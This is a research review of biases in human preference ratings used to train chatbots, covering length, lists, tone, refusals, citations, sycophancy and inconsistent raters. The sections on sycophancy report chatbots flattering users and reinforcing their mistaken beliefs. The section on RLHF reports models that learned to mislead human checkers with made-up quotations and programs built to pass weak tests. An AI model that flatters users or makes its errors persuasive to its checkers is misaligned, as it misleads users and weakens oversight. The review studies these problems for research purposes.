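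The effect of length also varied between participants. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports an average length effect of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these effects follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants gave longer answers lower scores, other things being equal.

### Useful detail and padding

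Raters choose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, but someone who predicted their choices from length alone would be wrong more than four times in ten. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which a language model applied the principle of preferring the longer answer to comparisons from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The principle was relevant to more than 96% of pairs and matched 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM.

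The difference is even less visible in HH-RLHF, the public name for Anthropic's comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that the chosen text was only 2.87 words longer on average. This could mean that raters hardly cared about length, or that longer answers won on some prompts and lost on others.

None of these figures separates useful detail from padding, but a design described in *Judging the Judges* (2026) does. In 50 pairs, one answer expands on the other without adding facts. In a second set, the longer answer is more complete. A judge who cares only about length will pick the longer answer in both sets, while one who cares only about content will pick it only in the second. The study tested language models rather than people, and three of them leaned towards the padded answers, even though they picked the more complete answer in 88% to 100%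 of the second set.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a related experiment with human raters. A language model took answers to 100 short questions from Arena and rewrote each one to make it wordier, then rewrote the result to remove the extra wordiness. Raters compared the two rewrites, so neither had the advantage of being the original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. The researchers made similar sets of 100 pairs for list formatting, technical jargon, vagueness and flattery.

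Averaged across the five properties, the amount of a property in a response had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences. These averages don't measure the effect of length alone. On wordiness, reward models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and often disagreed with the human majority. Language models acting as judges also differed most from people on wordiness and vagueness. The experiment gives little reason to think that people reward wordiness as much as the models trained to imitate them do.

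The rewrites also changed more than length. One published example starts with a 10-word sentence about how exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word version adds a suggestion to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, but it also replaces stronger muscles with "muscular fortification". A rater might choose it for the advice or reject it for the clumsy language, and neither choice would show a preference about length.

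It may be hard for raters to tell useful detail from padding. PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but this perception had almost no relation to the density of numbers and names in an answer, a proxy for how much information it contained. Participants may have learned more from the longer answers or taken length as a sign that an answer was informative.

### Formatting

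The evidence that raters prefer lists is more consistent. On Arena, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) raised the win rate by 19 points with length held equal. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points, so a list beat equally long prose about three times in four.

These are associations, but Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this more directly in their rewriting experiment. In their example, a sentence naming three benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of almost the same benefits. Reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs and differed from the human majority in only about 15%, so most raters must have preferred the list in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more.

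That is higher than the 65.5% win rate for structured answers in 2,500 comparisons used to train reward models. The experiment used short, single-sentence questions, many of which probably suit a list. Training data covers a wider range of requests, including requests for stories or letters of condolence, where a list would be a poor choice.

How much a list helps also depends on what else differs between the answers. Community Alignment's answers were fairly consistent in style, so a list may have been especially noticeable. Lists and headings added only 1.93 points in PRISM, perhaps because its answers were so short that there was little to organize. People also disagree about lists, and in Community Alignment the strength of the preference varied with raters' age, gender and education.

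### Tone

Reddit users upvoted the kind of informality that participants in other studies disliked. Informal language or slang raised a comment's win rate by 7 points, and anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raised it by 10. In PRISM, by contrast, a neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language added 9 points.

Movva and colleagues found these features separately in each dataset, so similar descriptions could refer to different things. To compare the datasets more directly, they had a language model label 10,000 random pairs from each for the same list of properties. Arena voters still strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations or emojis, while in PRISM that tone had the largest negative effect of any property compared. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF.

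Differences in the task could explain much of this. Arena visitors could ask for anything, including jokes, while about 61% of the PRISM conversations concerned participants' values or a controversial subject. A joke that works in a chat about films may seem dismissive in one about abortion.

The raters differ too. PRISM recruited and paid its participants, while Arena voters and Reddit users chose to take part. Many people read Reddit for entertainment, and those who vote on comments do so in a public discussion and may not have asked the question themselves.

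People wrote the Reddit comments, and the analysis kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. A joke popular enough to pass this filter is probably funnier than an average joke from a chatbot, so the Reddit result doesn't show that a chatbot would please the same readers by joking more.

Simple measures of warmth barely predict which response raters choose. In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found correlations with being chosen of about 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers such as "please". Such word counts don't distinguish sincere support from stock phrases. But even in the rewriting experiment, where the contrast was much stronger, raters chose the flattering, agreeable version only about half the time, while the model judges chose it in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

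When only one of the answers being compared in the reward models' training data contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. This may be because experts and stronger models use more jargon in good answers, rather than because people like it. In the rewriting experiment, which kept the rest of the answer as similar as possible, raters favoured jargon much less often than the reward models did.

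### Refusals and caution

Refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature on Arena. Movva and colleagues found that a refusal lowered the win rate by 31 points, so an answer that refused won about 35% of the time against an equally long one that didn't. Other datasets produced the opposite result for harmful requests:

| Dataset | What the answer did | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refused the request | −31 |
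| Chatbot Arena | Avoided sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 |
| PRISM | Declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | Fulfilled a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |

Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They found mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, not overcautious refusals of harmless questions, and voters chose the answer that complied. When they removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused, about 8.8% of the data, the advantage of sexual content stayed the same, so dislike of refusals alone can't account for that advantage.

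The instructions help explain why raters favored refusals more in HH-RLHF than on Arena. For its harmlessness comparisons, Anthropic asked raters to pick the more harmful answer, whereas Arena voters get no such instruction and usually want the model to do what they have just asked. The same person could therefore vote against a refusal on Arena and favor one in Anthropic's study. Self-selection may widen the gap, because an anonymous public site can attract people who want to see what models will agree to write.

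The refusals also concerned different subjects. PRISM participants raised subjects such as abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, which a model can discuss without helping anyone to cause harm. Substantive information about abortion added 11 points and neutral discussion of religion added 9, while a lack of substance on Israel and Palestine subtracted 18. Stating firm opinions subtracted 8. Participants generally wanted the model to discuss the subject without taking a side. The regression in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* is consistent with this, since the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations on controversial subjects than in those on a subject of the participant's choice.

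Opposite preferences can cancel out within a single dataset. In HH-RLHF, answers lost 14 points when they deflected or expressed uncertainty instead of answering directly, and the same amount when they engaged with violent or illegal requests. If half the requests were dangerous, and raters chose the refusal 70% of the time for those and 30% for the others, refusals would win half of all comparisons, even though whether an answer refused influenced raters in both cases.

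This may be why Oprea and Bâra found almost the same refusal rate, 72% to 73%, among chosen and rejected answers. They conclude that refusal alone does little to distinguish the two. But these rates average over dangerous and harmless requests, and they seem high for single replies. If the program also counted refusals in earlier turns of the conversation, which both answers share, that would have made the two rates look more alike.

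Oprea and Bâra's second analysis shows that features with weak average effects can still be useful. They gave reward models four features alongside the text: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refused, and how similar it was to the prompt. For the best model, this raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.84, while adding only refusal raised it to 0.76 and adding only toxicity raised it to 0.80. They attribute the larger gain from all four to interactions, such as a refusal mattering more in some contexts than in others. They tested the features only one at a time and all together, so the results don't show which combinations mattered.

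Cautious and noncommittal framing carried a 21-point penalty on Arena, but warnings and caveats made almost no difference to scores in PRISM. These results may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. The Arena feature includes disclaimers, hypotheticals and attributing views to other people, which can amount to avoiding the question. Movva and colleagues also controlled only for length, so the penalty may partly reflect raters' dislike of refusals. The PRISM regression counted particular phrases and adjusted for refusal language separately. Raters may therefore penalize caution that replaces an answer but not caveats attached to a full one. In PRISM, caveats were also almost unrelated to perceived safety.

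Task, population and sampling all change from one dataset to the next, so comparing datasets can't show how much each affects the ratings. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers could randomly divide one pool of raters into two groups and show both the same pairs of answers. One group would say which answer they would rather receive, and the other would say which answer a public chatbot should give. Until someone runs that test, developers who combine Arena votes with HH-RLHF will train a reward model on contradictory judgements about whether to refuse a dangerous request.

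## How raters judge accuracy, confidence and agreement

Raters can quickly see that an answer is long, uses a list or refuses a request, but to tell whether it is accurate, they need to know the subject or have the time and sources to look it up. Raters who can't tell still have to choose, so they are likely to rely on cues such as a confident tone, several citations or agreement with what the user already thinks.

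Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much harder it is to judge accuracy than to spot a refusal. They had Prolific workers check 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. Models from 2023 wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 on whether a text refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

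Other workers scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, and much more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented the user's request. This could mean that raters care less about accuracy, or that they missed many of the errors. The analysis also relied on crowdworkers to mark the errors. If they marked factual errors unreliably, the estimated effect of those errors would be too small.

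### Asking about accuracy separately

If an overall verdict gives accuracy too little weight, researchers can ask about accuracy separately. But an attention check in the same study suggests that raters find it hard to judge accuracy independently of a text's other qualities. Hosking and colleagues included texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant to the prompt shown did not make these texts less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. Raters still marked them as containing more factual errors and contradicting themselves more often.

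The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of the whole answer that influences each judgement. They suggest precise instructions, several worked examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of raters. Researchers could also ask about single claims instead of whole answers, since a rater checking one date has less reason to consider whether the rest of the answer was useful.

### Why assertive answers seem more accurate

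In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by giving models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions were to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, a second scored quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, more carefully, to estimate the true error rates.

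Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, whereas the crowdworkers found more. These figures exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% with the cautious instruction.

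The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors barely changed with the complexity of the language, although the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex answers.

The researchers had a hypothesis and could presumably recognize an assertive answer, so they were not neutral judges. The instruction may also have changed more than the tone, since assertive answers may contain more specific claims, whose errors are harder to spot without looking them up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive answers, but weaker evidence that the tone alone is responsible.

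Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters may have liked answers for being assertive or seen good answers as more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. They offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

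### Citations as a sign of accuracy

Anthropic's early raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Newer chatbots can search the web and cite real pages, but those pages may not support the claims they are cited for. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how citations relate to votes. They added a section to Chatbot Arena in which all the models could search the web, and collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

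The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for properties of the answers. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage on the study's normalized scale multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.23, giving it about a 55% chance against an otherwise equal answer. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334, but fell to 0.156 when users only wanted to look up a fact.

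Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims, read the pages cited for them, and labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

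Voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as relevant ones, which suggests that few of them opened the links. The answers they chose may still have been true, because a claim can be true even if the page cited for it doesn't support it. For some of the citations labelled irrelevant, the model had cited a related page or drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the source. The result is also only a correlation, and models that cited more web pages because they retrieved more may also have found better information.

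In another of the study's comparisons, voters on the ordinary Arena compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and the researchers hid the search version's inline citations. Across 544 votes, neither version had a significant lead overall, but voters preferred the search version for factual questions. Miroyan and colleagues think its answers were more precise, with more dates, names and statistics. Voters may have recognized better information or taken the precision itself as a sign of accuracy.

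An experiment could separate these explanations by attaching supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none to the same answer. Researchers who want raters to check claims against citations could also show the relevant passage next to each claim. Reading these passages would take much less effort than opening every cited web page. In Search Arena, answers to requests for recommendations cited about six or seven sources.

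### Agreement with the user in preference data

Users often reveal what they believe when they ask a question, so an answer can be preferred because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's comparisons. Their regression on 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. This was almost as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, which had reached about 72%.

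Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest of those features, though not always the strongest when the researchers varied the analysis. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

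The regression couldn't show how raters handled that conflict because it treated agreement with a correct user the same as agreement with a mistaken one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, separated the two. They had a language model label each claim a user made, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and then rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. In a test on 299 examples, the model's judgment of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

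The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one. Each margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
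| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin for contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Margin for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's comparisons and on Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Many pairs in Community Alignment were tied on agreeableness, which is unsurprising because one model wrote all the answers to each prompt. These ties don't explain the near-even split, since the 52% covers only pairs that differed.

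Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not have a general preference for flattery, because much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits Anthropic's comparisons and Community Alignment better than Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for moral or interpersonal claims that the model judged invalid. The margin on Arena was also larger when a lot depended on the user's claim (16.3 points) than when little did (7.8), whereas in Anthropic's data it was smaller (2.9 compared with 12.5).

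One possible reason is that Arena voters judge answers to their own claims. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend may not want to hear that the friend was right, whereas a paid rater reading the same exchange has no personal stake in it. The conversations and answers also differ between the datasets, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. Researchers could test it by having a second group of raters judge the same Arena pairs.

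Raters with no stake in a claim can still fail to recognize a bad argument. Some did when Sharma and colleagues asked them to choose between responses that corrected a misconception and responses that defended it persuasively. The defences were unusually strong because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

The quality of the correction also mattered. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive defence of the user's misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the defence, though the defence still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. If a study finds that raters prefer agreement, researchers should therefore check whether the answers that disagreed were also less informative.

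Sycophancy also has sources other than human ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge, instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down. The researchers had, however, chosen values that were likely to have this effect. In a separate test of 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no further training. A chatbot that stores information about its users could therefore become more sycophantic even if its developers had removed all sycophancy from the preference data.

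### How people rate and trust agreeable advice

People often like talking to sycophantic chatbots. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarizes two sets of experiments from 2025. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice on personal conflicts left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

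A rating at the end of such a conversation would count in the chatbot's favour even if the advice had made things worse. Developers who train on users' ratings can reinforce the behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

Batista and Griffiths tested whether agreement also stops people from learning. They asked 557 participants to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people's first guess is narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and said how confident they were. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

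The researchers argue that even a perfectly logical person can be misled if the chatbot chooses examples to fit their guess. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "goes up by two" and a 40% chance that it is "all even", and that one even sequence in ten goes up by two. They propose "goes up by two", and the chatbot shows them 8-10-12. If they assume that the chatbot ignored their guess, Bayes' rule gives them a new confidence of:

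0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94

They have become much more certain of a wrong rule. If the chatbot had picked an even sequence at random, nine times in ten it would have shown one that rules out their guess, such as 2-8-14.

The experiment varied how GPT-5.1 chose its sequences:

| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even sequences | 29.5% |
| Contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
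| Praise and validate the participant | 11.8% |
| Confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and raised their confidence by a similar amount. It did no better than the openly flattering version, so a study that measured sycophancy only by counting compliments could miss the problem. Each group had only about 100 people, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is too large to be explained that way.

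This study shows why participants' confidence would be a poor measure of how much the conversation with the chatbot had helped them, although they never rated its answers. For tasks with a known answer, researchers can measure learning directly by checking what participants get right afterwards.

### When training takes advantage of raters' mistakes

If raters reward persuasive mistakes, a model trained on their judgements might learn to make its mistakes more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by having people check answers from small models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 raters with experience of careful reading had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the other task,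 ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. The task-specific reward imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, while the general one came from a reward model trained on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in a problem's official set, because a pilot study had shown that people checked programs with only a few simple tests.

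RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but raters became worse at judging them:

| Task and reward | Raters' errors before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than if they had guessed. The trained models produced more convincing made-up quotations and statistics, and more consistent arguments for the wrong answer. Their programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

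### How far the result depends on the time limit and the reward

A passage in the study had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they could only search for relevant parts and weigh the model's argument. The programming raters used about nine of their ten minutes on average. The limits were the same before and after RLHF, so they can't by themselves explain why raters got worse. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limits, and raters might have caught many of the new errors with more time. The official answers to the reading questions came from groups of people who had no time limit.

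When Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for being correct, the models became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading questions, raters more often said they were unsure, because this training had not taught the model to argue convincingly.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found more serious problems with the reading task. The reward models didn't receive the passage, so they couldn't assess whether an argument was true. The language model received only the beginning of the passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, this excerpt was too short to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Under these conditions, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

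Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they kept the new model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and most of it from the language model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning also made some difference.

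Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, though they found that the programming model had also received shortened prompts in about a third of cases. The original human results are therefore still evidence that raters can become worse at checking a model after it is trained, but they reveal little about how often this happens when developers give models the information they need. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team considered limited information a realistic part of human evaluation. Many hurried raters do work with limited information, but developers can usually give a reward model the document that a question is about. The rerun also doesn't settle how current models behave, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024.

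### Aids for checking answers

In the reading task, a simple program could have searched the passage for each quotation and told raters which ones did not appear in it. Raters would then not have spent their three minutes looking for sentences that didn't exist. The program would not have caught real quotations taken out of context, which the models also used.

Language models can also help raters find errors that a text search can't. Wen and colleagues write that a model can split a task into smaller parts, write test cases, criticize an answer, or debate another model. They note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, and they name Saunders and colleagues' (2022) work on model-written critiques as an exception. A critique that helps raters notice a missing step may not help much against an argument that a model has learned to make convincing.

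Critiques can also be wrong, and raters may follow them anyway, just as the raters in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment adopted the labels that GPT-4 suggested. Counting only the errors that raters catch would miss the correct answers that wrong critiques lead them to reject. Suppose that raters check 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Without critiques, they reject 55 of the wrong answers and approve 85 of the correct ones. With critiques, they reject 75 of the wrong answers but approve only 65 of the correct ones. They catch 20 more errors but also reject 20 more correct answers, so they judge 140 of the 200 answers correctly in both cases.

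## Whether ratings reflect stable preferences that raters understand

A critique or a longer time limit can help a rater who wants the accurate answer but has missed an error, but can't much help one who has no view about which answer is better or would judge the same answers differently tomorrow. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this problem before deciding how to combine raters' judgements, because averaging can't recover preferences that the raters didn't have.

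### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM. Each set of scores below was given by one participant to the same answer.

| Kind of response | What happens | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
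| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the score cautiously |
| Artefact of the task | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | An answer that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
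| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may be unsettled | An answer that agreed with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The idea that people answer questions without holding an opinion comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly on several issues. Many of them apparently had no stable opinion but answered anyway. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey could change the results greatly.

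The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked for them, rather than recalling ones they already hold. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people who choose A over B may still score B higher on a scale. Wording can also affect responses. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which mean the same thing.

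A rater comparing two answers on a screen has more to go on than someone answering an abstract policy question, so Ghafouri and colleagues apply these findings mainly to judgements about matters of value, such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

### What repeated judgements can reveal

Researchers can test which ratings reflect a stable view by showing raters the same item again later, rewording it without changing its meaning, or reversing the order of the answers. They can also check whether a rater takes similar positions on different items about the same value. None of these tests would detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something else, because that rater's ratings would be consistent.

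Test–retest consistency is easy to calculate but harder to interpret. Suppose a rater has a firm preference on a share g of the pairs and guesses on the rest. When the pairs appear again, the rater will repeat all the firm choices and half of the guesses:

consistency = g + (1 − g) / 2

A rater who repeats 62.5% of their choices could have firm preferences on only 25% of the pairs and guess on the rest. A rater with a weak preference on every pair, who picks the favoured answer three times in four, would also repeat 62.5% of their choices (0.75² + 0.25²). All of the second rater's choices carry some information about their preferences, unlike the first rater's guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can reasonably train on weak preferences like the second rater's, so a low consistency score alone isn't a reason to discard the data.

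### Scores that changed in PRISM

PRISM's designers did not plan to repeat items, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched the data for accidental repeats. They found 683 pairs in which the same participant had scored answers to almost identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

However, the two answers had the same text in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, one answer may simply have been better.

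An appendix gives a much higher rate. At the same threshold for similar prompts, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) differ by at least 15 points. Pairing all the answers that participants scored side by side in their opening turns would produce about this many pairs. If the larger pool consists mostly of such pairs, the 55% largely reflects participants telling better answers from worse ones. The same doubt applies to the claim that a typical participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of their similar pairs, because that figure fits the larger pool better than the 683.

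The clearest evidence comes from 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. The scores within each pair differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the pairs as showing no real attitude, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate how common each kind of response is. Doing so would also require counting the identical repeats that received similar scores. The 57% is therefore not the share of PRISM's scores, or even of its repeated scores, that reflect no attitude. One person can also account for several cases, since the three scores for "Hi there!" make three pairs.

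The classification also depended on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as showing no real attitude, because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. But participants saw up to four answers together in the opening turn, so a participant might have scored a plain greeting low next to a warmer one and high next to a worse one. This would be a reasonable way to use the scale, although it would make the scores hard to compare across conversations.

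### Harm ratings and wording

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 47 of 281 cases (16.7%), a rater's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. In 70.8% of cases, the scores were within 15 points of each other.

A rater's scores for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives differed by more than 30 points in only 5% of cases. For two questions about how security researchers reverse-engineer an app, the figure was 22%, and one rater scored the two questions 93 and 12. But the app questions had almost the same average scores, 48 and 49, so some raters thought the first was more harmful and others the second. This looks more like noise than a shared reaction to the wording.

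In the remaining pair, both prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One mentioned ignoring alarms and had an average rating of 80, while the other mentioned maximizing power output and averaged 65. The wording seems to have influenced many raters in the same direction. This fits the idea of a constructed preference, but raters may have thought the second prompt described a less dangerous aim. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say someone else should check those decisions.

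In four other pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly more harmful. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), the rater scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. All of these ratings are of users' requests, so they don't directly show how consistently people choose between two answers.

### Inconsistency and strictness

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters could change a dataset's overall verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme:

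ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance of random sets of the rater's scores

The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. According to the paper, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the pooled ratings more permissive as well as noisier.

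The ratio doesn't measure how often raters contradict themselves, because the prompts within a theme differ. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. A strict rater scores them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, for a variance of 14. A more discriminating rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a variance of 800. If random sets of either rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, their ratios are 0.014 and 0.8. The second rater counts as far less consistent, even though both put the prompts in order of severity and the second drew finer distinctions.

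Raters who give high scores have less room to vary, because the scale stops at 100. Dividing by the variance of each rater's own scores adjusts for how widely they use the scale overall, but not for scores that bunch near the top on certain themes. So the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from the ratio itself.

The changed verdicts are also less striking than they seem, because dividing the raters at the median removes half of them, not just a few unreliable ones. In a simulation with panels of five, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Removing a random half would change some close verdicts too, so researchers would need that comparison to work out how much inconsistency matters.

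### Objections and replies

One objection is that statisticians already have ways to handle unreliable raters. For example, a version of the Bradley–Terry model can give each rater their own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise setting would treat a guess the same as a judgement that depends on wording, although developers should drop the guess and fix the wording. They add that ordinary noise models can't easily represent errors that all lean in one direction. Their evidence that errors lean this way is the link between inconsistency and permissive ratings, so the strength of this part of the reply depends on the strength of the ratio.

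Large datasets average out random errors, but they don't remove a bias that most raters share. If the wording of a prompt makes most raters see less harm in it, adding more raters will only make the distorted average more precise.

Inconsistency might also come from inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently, and that it varied with the wording and the content. Information about the raters, such as their age, education and politics, barely predicted who was inconsistent, so developers could not use it to screen them out in advance. Still, attention checks may miss a careful rater who loses concentration for a few items.

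Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items for a reliable estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish how common unstable responses are in other datasets, or whether removing them would improve reward models.

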